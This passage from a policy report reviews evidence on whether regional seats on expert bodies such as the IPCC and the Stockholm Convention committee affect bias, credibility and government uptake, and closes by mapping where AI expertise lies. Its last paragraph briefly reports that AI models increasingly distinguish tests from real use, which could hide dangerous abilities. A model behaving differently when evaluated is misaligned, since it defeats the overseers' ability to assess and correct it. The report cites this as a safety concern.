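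It is harder to rule out that governments write better comments on subjects in which their country has strong researchers. Suppose Britain is unusually good at research on energy demand. The IPCC would then appoint more British academics to that chapter, and British officials could consult the academics' colleagues before commenting on it. Authors of any nationality might accept these comments because they were right. The country effect doesn't remove this problem, since it captures how good British comments are in general, not on energy demand in particular. A measure of readability doesn't show whether a comment is correct either.

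An experiment within the survey came closer to isolating the effect of nationality. Crippa and Bayer showed 167 authors six invented draft statements, each with a comment from a government, and asked whether they would change the text. They varied at random whether the comment came from the government of the country where the author worked. Authors were about five percentage points less likely to accept comments from that government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the experiment, Crippa and Bayer had publicly registered a prediction that authors would be more likely to accept them.

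The experiment had too few participants to detect a small effect, but a strong personal bias towards one's own government should have been visible. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors behaved differently in the experiment because they decided alone and without the full report to justify a change, whereas real teams share responsibility and can cite the chapters. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it yet. Among the authors who were not researchers, comments from their own country's government fared almost 20 points worse. Crippa and Bayer think these authors may have overcorrected to avoid looking partisan. This group had only 19 members, so the result deserves little weight.

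Crippa and Bayer attribute the original pattern to career incentives. An academic might accept a government's comment because it promotes their research area, which could attract more public funding. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said that IPCC reports influence national research priorities. About half had felt a conflict between scientific integrity and promoting their own work, or had heard other authors describe one. These answers make the explanation believable, but they don't show that a career motive drove any particular decision.

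The evidence against direct government pressure is also weaker than Crippa and Bayer suggest. They argue that if governments were pressuring authors, the effect should be largest among officials, and they found no clear effect among authors working outside research. But only about 5% of authors worked for national ministries, and the study groups them with staff of companies and international organisations. The estimate for this mixed group is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for academics.

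The study gives good evidence that governments whose countries had more academic authors were more successful, but much weaker evidence that favouritism was the reason. It covers only one summary, and it is unclear whether the same thing happens on a treaty committee, where a member may be the only person from their country.

### Consequences for regional seats

Either explanation would give countries with few authors a reason to want more. If authors favour the governments of the countries where they work, governments without any lose influence over the text. St Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and St Lucia all sent many comments on the summary, and small islands have much at stake in its conclusions. If the advantage comes from expertise, a country with more researchers on a subject can send more useful comments. But authors aren't indispensable, since St Lucia and Belgium had high success rates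 with few or none.

But if favouritism is the cause, appointing people from more countries would spread the bias without reducing it. More governments would have a sympathetic reader, and the text would still depend partly on who those readers were. A body could instead ask members from other countries to judge each government's comments, although its decisions would lose some local knowledge. Publishing who handled each comment might discourage favouritism by exposing authors to their colleagues' criticism, but it would also let governments see who had been loyal, which they can't now do at the IPCC.

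The study also measured ties to a country, not to a region. If a Ghanaian academic makes Ghana's comments more successful, Zambia's may not do any better. The African parties share eight seats on the Stockholm Convention's review committee, so most African governments have no national on it in any given term. Those governments would benefit only if the members also looked out for neighbouring countries, by consulting them before meetings or raising their evidence.

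## Whether composition makes advice more credible

Game theorists have worked out when it is rational to give more weight to an adviser who shares one's interests. Under certain conditions, their work supports the idea that regional seats make governments more willing to believe a committee's advice. Survey researchers have tested how people respond to the make-up of international bodies. Their evidence is stronger for race and gender than for nationality or region, and very little of it comes from treaty negotiators.

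### Why a like-minded adviser can be more convincing

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advisers who already share their leanings, and that this can hold even if biased advice is no easier to obtain than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. When advisers recommend something against their known leanings, the surprise alerts a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser could not signal in the same way.

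Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a pesticide its farmers depend on. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the pesticide is seriously harmful. A restriction would cost the country $50 million, and leaving a harmful pesticide on the market would cost $100 million. The government should therefore restrict the pesticide only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 50%, so without further advice it leaves the pesticide unrestricted.

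Two equally skilled toxicologists examine the evidence, which may turn out to be strong, mixed or weak.

| Evidence | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless | Chance of harm given this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Mixed | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Weak | 10% | 40% | 10% |

One toxicologist weighs the costs as the government does and warns only when the evidence is strong. The other, a stranger from a country that doesn't grow the crop, values the farmers' losses at only $15 million. The stranger thinks a restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 15%, and so also warns when the evidence is mixed.

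The government can't read the evidence and hears only whether an expert has warned. After a warning from the like-minded toxicologist, it puts the chance of harm at

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

and restricts the pesticide. After a warning from the stranger, the figure is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

and the government does nothing. It ignores the stranger even when the evidence is strong, because it can't tell those occasions from the ones when the evidence is mixed. Asking the stranger to grade the evidence wouldn't help much. If the government believed the grades, the stranger would have a reason to call mixed evidence strong.

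However, the government's estimate falls further if the stranger says no warning is needed (to 10%) than if the like-minded toxicologist says so (to 16%).

But shared interests can't make up for a lack of skill. If the like-minded toxicologist often misread the evidence, issuing warnings for 45% of harmful pesticides and 20% of harmless ones, a warning would raise the government's estimate only to 49%, and the government would still do nothing. Giving a regional seat to a weak candidate can therefore lose the advantage the seat was meant to provide.

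*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, a leader who started with both may drop the aligned one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. Adding a trusted colleague to a group of specialists therefore doesn't always improve the advice.

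In the pesticide example, the expert's nationality matters only as a clue to how they value the farmers' losses. An agronomist from another country that grows the same crop might value them as the government does, while a compatriot who campaigns against pesticides might not. Membership in a UN regional group is an even weaker clue, because each group combines countries with very different economies. The example also assumes that the government can't check the evidence, but a ministry with its own toxicologists can assess the Stockholm committee's risk profiles itself. If the theory is right, the members' identity should matter most to governments with few specialists.

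### Advising governments with different interests

International bodies often have to issue warnings that match their known leanings. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, seems likely to favour precautions against a disease when others will pay for them. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, point out that governments have reason to doubt such warnings because the organisations don't pay for the policies they recommend.

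Fang and Stone modelled a government that can set policy itself or delegate the decision to a domestic expert who knows local conditions. If the expert shares the international body's aims, the body always wants the expert in charge, so it has an incentive to warn of a crisis even when there is none, and the government ignores its warnings. But if the expert is likely to favour strict precautions whatever the facts, the body wants the expert in charge only when the danger is real, so the government can believe its warning. This suggests that a committee might gain credibility by being more moderate than a country's own campaigners, whether or not it includes anyone from that country.

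A treaty committee also has to convince many governments at once. In *A Servant of Two Masters*, Johns (2007) modelled an international official who reports publicly to two policymakers before they bargain over a policy. If the result binds both policymakers, they most prefer a moderate official. If at least one can leave the negotiations and act alone, a biased official can be the best choice. Johns illustrated the model with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003.

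Most parties to the Stockholm Convention can refuse a new listing, so they resemble policymakers who can opt out. This might justify seats for experts who are close to particular governments, although a model with one official and two policymakers is far simpler than a committee advising a conference of governments. None of these models is a test of how real governments behave.

### Race and gender on an expert panel

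Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, ran an experiment about an expert panel, which makes it more relevant to treaty committees than studies of courts or leaders. In August 2019 they asked 2,557 American adults to imagine a surge of refugees at the US border and a UN refugee agency team of eight experts sent to inspect detention centres in Mexico, where refugees were waiting for transfer to the United States.

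Each respondent saw photographs of one of four panels, chosen at random. The panel then either criticised the treatment of the refugees and called for faster transfers, or found nothing wrong. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave a favourable answer to each question, averaged over the two kinds of report.

| Panel | Process was fair | Panel can be trusted | Good outcome for refugees | Good outcome for Americans |
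|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 38.9 | 42.5 | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| Men of several races | 41.9 | 49.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| White men and women | 41.5 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Men and women of several races | 52.4 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

The panel that was mixed in both race and gender scored 13.5 percentage points higher for fairness than the panel of white men, and about 12 points higher for trust. Changing only race or only gender had smaller effects, most of them not statistically significant. Changing both raised the fairness score by more than the two separate gains combined, which total less than six points.

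The panel's make-up also affected how people judged its conclusions when it cleared the United States, the finding respondents liked less on average. In that case, the fully mixed panel raised the share who thought the outcome good for Americans by 13 points and the share who thought it good for refugees by eight. When the panel criticised the United States, its make-up made no significant difference to either judgement. Chow and Han conclude that a diverse panel can make an unwelcome finding easier to accept. Another possible, narrower explanation is that respondents suspected a panel of white men of excusing the United States too readily.

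The effects were significant among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans, whose party held the presidency at the time. A change that raises average trust may therefore do little to raise it among supporters of a sceptical government.

In October 2021 Chow and Han surveyed another 2,901 Americans. The results for fairness, trust and the outcome for refugees held up, but the result for Americans did not. Showing some respondents country names next to the photographs didn't change the results, which suggests people were reacting to race and gender rather than guessing at nationality. But the labels covered only four European and four Latin American countries, so the experiment didn't show how Americans would react to a fellow American or a Chinese expert on the panel.

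In the United States, refugee policy is also closely tied to arguments about race, and Chow and Han don't expect the same effect in areas such as military security. A chemicals committee seems closer to those areas, because few people associate race with questions such as how long a pesticide persists.

### Race and region of origin

Most of the world's Black people live in Africa, so an experiment that describes an official as Black may also lead people to assume the official is African. To separate race from region, *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Steinberg and McDowell 2024) used leaders with two nationalities. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who leads the World Trade Organization (WTO), is both Nigerian and American. Gilbert Houngbo, who leads the International Labour Organization (ILO), is from Togo and has Canadian citizenship.

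In 2021 about 2,000 South Africans and 3,000 Americans, split almost evenly between Black and white respondents, read a short description of the WTO. Some read that its new leader was American, some that the leader was a Black American and some that the leader was a Black African. They rated their confidence in the WTO from 0 to 10. A 2023 survey of 3,050 Americans used the same method for the ILO, with the leader described as Canadian or Black Canadian. It also described an invented organisation and asked whether its funding should rise or fall, also on an 11-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when respondents read that the leader was Black.

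| Organisation and country | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, South Africa | +0.6 | +0.13 |
| WTO, United States | +0.7 | +0.34 |
| ILO, United States | More than +1 | Less than half as much |
| Invented organisation, United States | +0.37 | −0.01 |

The effects on white respondents' confidence in the WTO were not significant at the 5% level. The difference between Black and white respondents was significant for the ILO but not in either WTO experiment. In Kenya, three experiments with 1,000 Black respondents also found positive effects, though smaller than among Black Americans. There were ten experiments in all, including two on the WHO, and a Black leader significantly raised Black respondents' ratings in nine of them.

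The leader's region of origin made little difference. Average confidence in the WTO was very similar whether people read about a Black American or a Black African leader, even among Black South Africans, who shared a continent only with the African leader. This weakens the argument that regional seats build trust, because it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of an African appointment may come from race rather than region. However, a leader from South Africa itself might have had a larger effect, and the experiments concerned the head of an organisation, who is far more visible than an ordinary committee member.

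### When nationality matters

Nationality seems to matter more when people think an official's country has interests opposed to theirs. Han and Li tested this with the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry* (2024). In August 2020, they asked 1,451 Americans to imagine that another country had sued the United States for breaking international law. In the scenario, the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote against the United States.

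Some respondents learned nothing about the president's nationality. Others read that the president was from China, Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom. Everyone then answered four questions about whether the court was necessary, had worthwhile goals and should continue to make rulings. Han and Li combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1.

Presenting the court's president as Chinese lowered the court's score by 0.074, or 7.4 percent of the scale. None of the other nationalities had a significant effect. Because the Japanese judge had no significant effect, general prejudice against Asians is a less likely explanation for the Chinese result. Han and Li see the result for the Russian judge as evidence that only a judge from a rival superpower damages the court's standing. However, each of these five judges appeared to only a fraction of the respondents, so a small effect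 could have gone undetected.

In April 2021 they repeated the experiment with 659 Americans and found an effect of about the same size. A British version, with 667 respondents and a case against the United Kingdom, found no effect, although British views of China were also unfavourable. This fits the idea that rivalry matters more than dislike.

Han and Li warn that a Chinese judge who decides a case against the United States will probably change more minds than a Chinese member of an ordinary board. A technical committee is closer to the ordinary board, but its members may vote, and a listing can burden particular countries. A body with regional seats may have to include experts from rival states, so an appointment that reassures one government can alarm another. The United States, for instance, opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, but these experiments can't show whether the panel's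 membership was the reason.

People seem to care much less about nationality when a scientist's work doesn't threaten their country. For *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024) surveyed 8,441 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Mexico, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United States. Each person read four invented news items about discoveries such as a material that stores heat. The scientist was either from the respondent's own country or from the United States (China for American respondents).

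Respondents rated the scientist's competence, honesty and sense of responsibility from 1 to 4, and used the same scale to rate whether the research was trustworthy, deserved public money and should influence policy. Sharing the scientist's nationality raised the responsibility rating by 0.015 points and had no significant effect on the other five ratings. When Younger-Khan and colleagues combined the ratings into measures of trust in the scientist and trust in the science, shared nationality made no significant difference in any of the ten countries.

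Gender had slightly larger effects. Respondents rated men 0.020 points lower than women for competence, 0.024 lower for responsibility and 0.014 lower for honesty. The social importance of the research mattered far more. Respondents were 0.125 points more willing to let a discovery influence policy if it would affect more than a fifth of the people or homes concerned rather than a tiny fraction. Geneticists' research scored about 0.22 points higher for trustworthiness than education research, but the two fields were presented with different discoveries, so the field alone may not explain the gap.

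This experiment provides the best evidence here on credibility in the narrow sense, because its questions were directly about competence and the soundness of the research. Questions in the other experiments were mostly about fairness, confidence or whether an organisation should exist, which are closer to legitimacy. But Younger-Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided controversial subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Nobody loses much from a better way to store heat, so respondents had little reason to wonder whose interests the scientist favoured. The theory of biased advice predicts that an adviser's background matters when interests conflict, and the experiment didn't test that case.

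### Fair procedures and a country's own influence

A body's procedures and results can also affect trust. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some respondents read a favourable statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) before rating their confidence in that organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a statement.

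| Quality in the statement | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Promotes democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives members an equal say | 0.26 |

All six average effects were statistically significant, but an equal say, the quality closest to regional representation, had the smallest. When Dellmuth and colleagues separated the results by subject, an equal say had no significant effect on confidence in the IMF or in the UN's work on security or climate change. None of the six statements significantly affected confidence in the UN's climate work. The survey took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, and people may already have had firm views on climate change.

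The experiment did not vary the membership of any committee, so it can't show that composition is unimportant. It does suggest that a committee seeking public confidence has options besides changing its membership, such as meeting in public.

Tallberg and Verhaegen, in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, put similar questions to people with more influence over policy. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 722 members of national elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. About half were politicians, party officials, senior civil servants or diplomats, and the rest held leading positions in business, the media, research or campaign groups.

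The survey covered eight international institutions, but differences in confidence between countries closely matched differences in their formal representation only for the International Criminal Court. Of the German respondents, 98% had confidence in the court, as did 81% of the Brazilians, compared with 47% of the Russians, whose country is not a member. But governments that trust a court are also more likely to join it, so membership may not be the cause of the confidence. Confidence was lowest, at 31%, in South Africa, a member that had announced it would leave.

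Countries' representation on the UN Security Council poorly matched their respondents' confidence in it. In both the United States, which has a permanent seat and a veto, and Germany, which has neither, 55% of respondents had confidence in the council. Confidence in the G20, a group of large economies, was lower in South Africa, a member, than in the Philippines, a non-member (30% versus 43%).

Tallberg and Verhaegen then looked at individuals' answers about the IMF, the Security Council and the UN climate convention. People who thought their country had more influence in an institution were not significantly more likely to have confidence in it, after controlling for their other views. Satisfaction with each institution's fairness and effectiveness did predict confidence in it.

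The estimates don't rule out a modest effect of influence. For the Security Council, each step up a four-point scale of influence went with 48% higher odds of having confidence, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The link with fairness is hard to interpret, because people who already trust an institution may be more inclined to call it fair. The survey also covered only states' power in political bodies, where members openly represent governments, and experts who serve in a personal capacity may affect trust differently.

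### From survey respondents to treaty negotiators

Most of the experiments tested ordinary citizens, who usually know little about international bodies and may rely on a member's face or nationality. A treaty negotiator may know the committee's members personally, has instructions from a ministry and can ask a national specialist to read the report. That knowledge could make a member's region less important, or more important if the negotiator knows that a colleague from a neighbouring country raised the right objections.

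The descriptions in the experiments were also very short, at about 28 words in the original WTO experiment. Steinberg and McDowell roughly doubled this to 59 words in a follow-up with 1,200 Black Americans, and the effect of a Black leader was still 0.79 points. This is reassuring, but 59 words is far less than a full risk profile with months of committee discussion behind it. Respondents also gave their ratings straight away, so the results don't show whether the effects would survive a public dispute over the advice.

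Researchers could test this more closely by giving officials who prepare national positions the same technical report and varying the regional make-up of the committee said to have written it. They could ask whether the officials believed the findings and, separately, whether they thought the process was fair. They could also vary whether the recommendation would burden the official's country, since the theory predicts that an adviser's background matters most when it would. Each government has only a few such officials, so the sample would be small, and changing their beliefs might not change national policy.

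## Whether governments act on more representative advice

An official who trusts a committee may still lack the money or political backing to follow its advice, so evidence about trust doesn't settle whether a committee's composition affects how often governments act on its advice. Few researchers have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from studies of India and Brazil, two survey experiments on related questions, and the experience of people who have worked on IPCC reports.

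### How to measure uptake

The simplest measure is the share of recommendations that a treaty's parties adopt. Parties to the Stockholm Convention adopted all 22 of its committee's listing recommendations, so there is no rejected advice to compare and no way to tell from this record whether the committee's composition matters. Members may also hold back recommendations that they expect governments to refuse. Exemptions vary more from one chemical to the next, so the number that governments add to the committee's list may be a better measure of how closely they followed its advice.

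Changes in national policy are closer to what the experts want to achieve. But an amendment to the Stockholm Convention binds most parties unless they object, so a government can accept a ban without acting on it. To find out whether farmers had stopped using a banned pesticide, a researcher would need to look at import permits, sales or residues.

It is easier to count how often delegates cite an assessment in negotiations, since meeting records are usually public. But delegates can cite a report to support a position they already held, or to argue for waiting for the next one.

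Some of the influence of expert advice is too diffuse to measure. *Effectively empowering* (Maas, Montana and colleagues, 2021) describes research on Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Governments adopted some of the commission's recommendations quickly, while other effects were too gradual to separate from other influences on policy. The paper also cites a comparison of global environmental assessments, which suggested that their main impact may be on the terms of policy debate.

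### Why composition is hard to isolate

Clark and colleagues defined an assessment's influence as its ability to make governments adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the assessment, so researchers have to rely on comparisons, and the obvious ones are misleading.

One way to test whether governments act on more representative advice is to follow a single advisory body over time. The share of IPCC authors from institutions in the Global South more than tripled between the first report in 1990 and the sixth. During those years governments adopted the Paris Agreement and passed many climate laws, but the evidence of warming also became much stronger and solar power became much cheaper. The change in authorship may have contributed to these policies, but it is impossible to tell from the trend alone how much.

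Advisory bodies are also hard to compare because treaties deal with different kinds of problems. According to *What can be learned from experience with scientific advisory bodies*, the role of science varies with the kind of problem. Governments are less likely to follow advice when political conflict is intense and the science is uncertain. They probably also insist most on regional seats in those cases. A simple comparison could therefore make regional seats look harmful just because governments demand them for the hardest problems.

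Differences in funding can create the opposite illusion, making an expert on the committee seem to influence a country's decision when they don't. Suppose that 70% of countries with a well-funded chemicals agency ban a certain pesticide and 30% of other countries do, whether or not they have had an expert on the committee. If three-quarters of the countries with an expert have such an agency, and only a quarter of the rest do, then 60% of the countries with an expert will ban the pesticide, compared with 40% of the others, even though having an expert had no effect.

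Turnover on the Stockholm committee would allow a better test. Researchers could compare how a government treated chemicals the committee recommended while one of its nationals was a member with how it treated those recommended in other years. This would control for lasting differences between countries, such as wealth, but not for the possibility that governments seek a seat because they already plan to do more about chemicals.

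### India and the limits of global assessments

In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, Biermann examined how bodies such as the IPCC influenced Indian policymaking and concluded that they had a limited effect. The reasons included the low priority of global environmental problems in Indian politics, India's lack of independent research capacity on these problems, and the lack of Southern experts in the assessments.

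Only the last of these reasons directly supports regional seats. All three applied at once, so Biermann's study can't show how much more influence the assessments would have had with more Indian authors. The reasons are also connected, because a country with few specialists in a subject has few people to send to an assessment and few at home who can explain the results to a minister. Appointing one of these specialists to a chapter team helps with the assessment, but the ministry may see less of that person for a while.

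Biermann recommended involving more Southern experts in assessments, paying more attention to the social and economic circumstances of developing countries, and building those countries' research capacity. Biermann also preferred ongoing processes that can adapt, such as the IPCC, to single efforts such as the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Treaty committees already have this advantage because they are permanent and can respond to complaints about earlier work.

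In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, Biermann warned that even occasional bias can have a large effect on negotiations, because it reinforces a belief among many people in the South that they can't take "international science" at face value.

Governments may also distrust an assessment for good technical reasons. The IPCC's fourth report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, apparently sensed that glaciologists disagreed about this and commissioned a review of Indian research. He sought this second opinion even though the IPCC's chair at the time, Rajendra Pachauri, was also Indian. The 2009 review described a mixture of advancing and retreating glaciers and attributed no trend to human-caused climate change. Ramesh was right to doubt the date, which the IPCC later withdrew, but that doesn't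 mean everything in the Indian review was correct. More careful checking would have prevented this loss of trust, whatever the authors' nationalities.

### Brazilian scientists and Brazilian officials

Brazilian researchers contributed to the IPCC, but the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that their participation did not by itself lead Brazilian policymakers to trust the results. Lahsen linked developing countries' distrust of climate science to unequal power and unequal capacity to produce and frame the knowledge that negotiators use.

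The argument that a national or regional colleague will reassure a ministry has a serious problem. If officials think that foreign institutions chose the questions and methods, they may see a Brazilian author as having joined a foreign project. They would be especially likely to suspect this of an author who trained abroad and works mostly with colleagues there.

Brazilians have tried to strengthen the national role in climate advice in very different ways. A group of scientists created a Brazilian panel modelled on the IPCC. A senior climate policymaker tried to bring well-known scientists together to write replies to IPCC drafts whose data or theory ran against national interests. A national panel could make global findings easier for Brazilian officials to use, whereas the replies would help the government dispute them. Greater national expertise can therefore raise or lower uptake, and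 lower uptake isn't always a failure, because some objections may be correct.

India and Brazil both have many scientists and experienced diplomats. A small state that can't commission its own review might depend more on a trusted colleague from the region, so these two cases may understate the effect a seat could have in such a state.

### What international officials expect governments to do

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, surveyed people who deal with governments every day. In 2021 they invited about 12,000 permanent staff to take part, from 35 international organisations working on trade, development, finance, migration, security or climate change.

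Tokhi and colleagues gave each official a description of an invented organisation, varying four of its features at random, and asked how far its member states would comply with its rules and policies. They converted the answers from 978 officials to a scale from −2 ("not comply") to 2 ("fully comply"), with "don't know" at zero.

| Feature | Alternative | Change in expected compliance | Standard error |
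|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions for violations | Naming and shaming | +0.17 | 0.07 |
| All members can take part in decisions | A few powerful members dominate | +0.15 | 0.07 |
| Various sources of information, including inspections | Governments' own reports only | +0.08 | 0.06 |
| Staff produce knowledge with outside experts | Staff produce it alone | +0.06 | 0.06 |

Only sanctions and open decision-making had statistically significant effects, and neither effect was large. The gain from open decision-making is equivalent to about seven in every 100 officials changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply".

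Tokhi and colleagues concluded that, in officials' view, fair procedures do more for compliance than the way an organisation produces knowledge. Their figures don't establish that difference, because the two estimates are only about 0.09 apart and the uncertainty in that gap is just as large. The true effects could easily be equal.

Openness, as described to the officials, also corresponds only loosely to regional seats. It meant that every member state could take part in policy decisions, a right the parties to the Stockholm Convention would still have if all 31 of their experts came from Switzerland. The description didn't give the outside experts' nationalities, so the officials were not comparing a regionally balanced group with an unbalanced one.

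Finally, the officials were predicting what governments would do, so their answers are not evidence of how governments actually behaved. The officials have useful experience, but only 8.4% of those invited responded, and those who did may share a professional belief that fair treatment makes governments cooperate. The results are modest evidence that insiders expect inclusion to matter.

### More votes for developing countries at the IMF

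In 2016 an IMF reform took effect that raised developing countries' share of Executive Board votes by six percentage points and moved two board seats from European to developing countries. McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues used this reform in *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations* to test whether greater formal power for developing countries makes their citizens more willing to work with the IMF.

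The same experiment ran in Argentina, Turkey and China in 2019, with three groups reading different but true information about the IMF. One group read only a basic description. Another also read that recent reforms had shifted power from rich countries towards developing ones, and a third read that rich countries still had significantly more power.

The final question depended on each country's situation. Argentines said whether Argentina should continue its IMF programme, Turks said whether Turkey should seek the IMF's help, and Chinese respondents said whether China should support the IMF's role in the world economy. The table gives the effect of the reform message as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

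| Country | Respondents | Compared with the basic description | Compared with the message about unequal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,693 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Turkey | 1,840 | +3.6 | +4.9 |
| China | 2,191 | +3.0 | +3.8 |

The effects in Turkey and China were statistically significant. In Argentina, the difference between the two messages became significant only after McDowell and colleagues adjusted for respondents' age, party and other characteristics. The reform message still had no clear effect there compared with the basic description. Many Argentine respondents may already have made up their minds, because the survey took place a week before an election in which the IMF programme was a major issue.

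The message worked mainly by persuading people that the IMF treats borrowers fairly. McDowell and colleagues found little sign that people expected better loan terms. This fits the idea that representation can make a decision more acceptable without changing its content.

The reform message also referred to developing countries in general, not to the respondent's own country. It didn't mention that China had gained more votes than any other developing country, that Turkey had gained a few, or that Argentina had lost some. People in Turkey and China therefore reacted to a gain for a broad group that included them. A Zambian official might likewise be pleased to see a Ghanaian on a chemicals committee.

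In other respects, votes at the IMF are quite unlike expert seats. The board's 24 directors represent governments and decide on loans, and their voting power depends largely on countries' financial contributions. Many countries share a director, as 23 African countries do, which resembles a regional seat. But members of a treaty committee often serve in a personal capacity, and they only give advice. Shifting power over loans seems likely to affect attitudes more than shifting influence over advice, so the IMF result is probably an upper estimate for expert seats.

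Even these effects, a change of three or four percent in average attitudes, would not have altered the positions of leaders in Turkey or Argentina. More than half of the Turks who read only the basic description strongly opposed asking the IMF for help, and President Erdoğan had promised never to do so. In Argentina, Alberto Fernández, who won the election, argued against borrowing the rest of the loan.

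### What IPCC participants believe

Maas and colleagues note that many people think a diverse group of experts helps states accept an assessment. Some of the people who produce IPCC reports agree. One told Standring and the sociologist Rolf Lidskog that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact" because people wouldn't see it as representing the world's scientists or as relevant to politics.

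The contributor knows how governments receive IPCC reports and candidly concedes that the small group could do the technical work. But the remark is a prediction about a report that nobody has written. It also compares two processes that differ in much more than their authors' backgrounds, since governments comment on an IPCC report and approve its summaries. Without those steps, a report by six people would probably have less impact than an IPCC report even if the six came from different continents.

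When governments approve a report's text, their acceptance of its advice is also harder to interpret. Crippa and Bayer found that governments had more success in changing the text when more of its authors were academics from their country. A government that gets its changes may then find the report easier to use, partly because the advice is now closer to its existing policy.

Some people who select authors see a slower benefit. One told Standring and Lidskog that people without the strongest publication records may develop by taking part. If they later advise ministries or train students, appointing them could help remedy the weak research capacity that Biermann found in India. This might take a decade and would depend on the authors staying in the country or keeping close ties with it.

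### When narrow advice succeeds and balanced advice fails

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, comes fairly close to the contributor's imagined case. Only three authors of its physical science section came from developing countries. This evidently did not prevent agreement, since governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later and almost every state has joined it. However, the convention required little of developing countries, so they could accept it without much trust in the authors. Governments also took part in the IPCC's meetings from the start, which may have made up for some of the imbalance.

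Under the chemicals treaties, governments have acted on the advice of committees with regional seats in some cases and not in others. The Rotterdam Convention's parties still have not listed paraquat or chrysotile asbestos, whereas the Stockholm Convention's parties listed endosulfan in 2011 even though their committee had been divided over it. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* raises the question of how much longer the pesticide would otherwise have been used.

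The desertification convention's main science committee consists of government representatives and is open to every party. The parties later found ways to involve scientists more closely. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* suggests that this change helped the convention promote land degradation neutrality, the aim of balancing new damage to land with restoration elsewhere. The gain seems to have come from adding scientists to a body that already represented every party, but the scientists' own regional balance may still have mattered.

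Although the United States was well represented in the IPCC and its government had nominated experts for decades, it announced in January 2026 that it intended to withdraw.

Tandon found that the IPCC's seventh report has a record share of authors from Southern institutions. The report is unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether wider authorship has made governments more willing to use it.

These cases show that governments sometimes act without advice from a regionally balanced committee, and sometimes fail to act when they have it. It is still plausible that balance makes action somewhat more likely, especially for governments that have few specialists of their own and face a costly recommendation. Excluding a whole region would give its governments an easy reason to reject such advice, and a few seats could remove that reason. There is much less reason to expect a further gain from giving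 a region a sixth seat when it already has five, and no study described here has measured one.

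## Where AI expertise is concentrated

A treaty on AI would need advice on subjects as different as how companies train new models and how chatbots affect elections in Kenya. Few people outside a handful of companies know well how new models are trained, but people in almost every country can study effects like those on elections. How much expertise an advisory body would lose through a regional quota therefore depends on what it needs its members to know.

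### Five kinds of expertise

| Kind of expertise | Example of a question | Who has it | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier AI | Would a limit on computing power slow development? | Staff of a few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Very scarce |
| Evaluating frontier AI | Could a model help a novice make a weapon? | Company staff, government institutes, universities, non-profits | Scarce |
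| Chips and data centres | Could inspectors tell what a data centre is doing? | Chip makers, cloud companies, engineers | Concentrated, but in more countries |
| Security | Can a developer stop thieves from copying a model? | Security firms, universities, intelligence agencies | Widespread, except for frontier work |
| Effects in particular societies and languages | Is a chatbot's medical advice safe in Hausa? | Local researchers, doctors, teachers, officials | Widespread |

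Knowledge of model training is scarce partly because developers no longer publish much of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. For several of the largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the size of the training data and how long training took.

Outsiders can evaluate a model once it is public. If the developer releases its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run and examine it directly. With most leading American models, outsiders can only send questions and study the answers. Companies also run their own safety tests, but the index found that they rarely report the results in a form that can be compared across companies, according to AI News.

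Even insiders find it difficult to evaluate AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Few people seem to work on such problems. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

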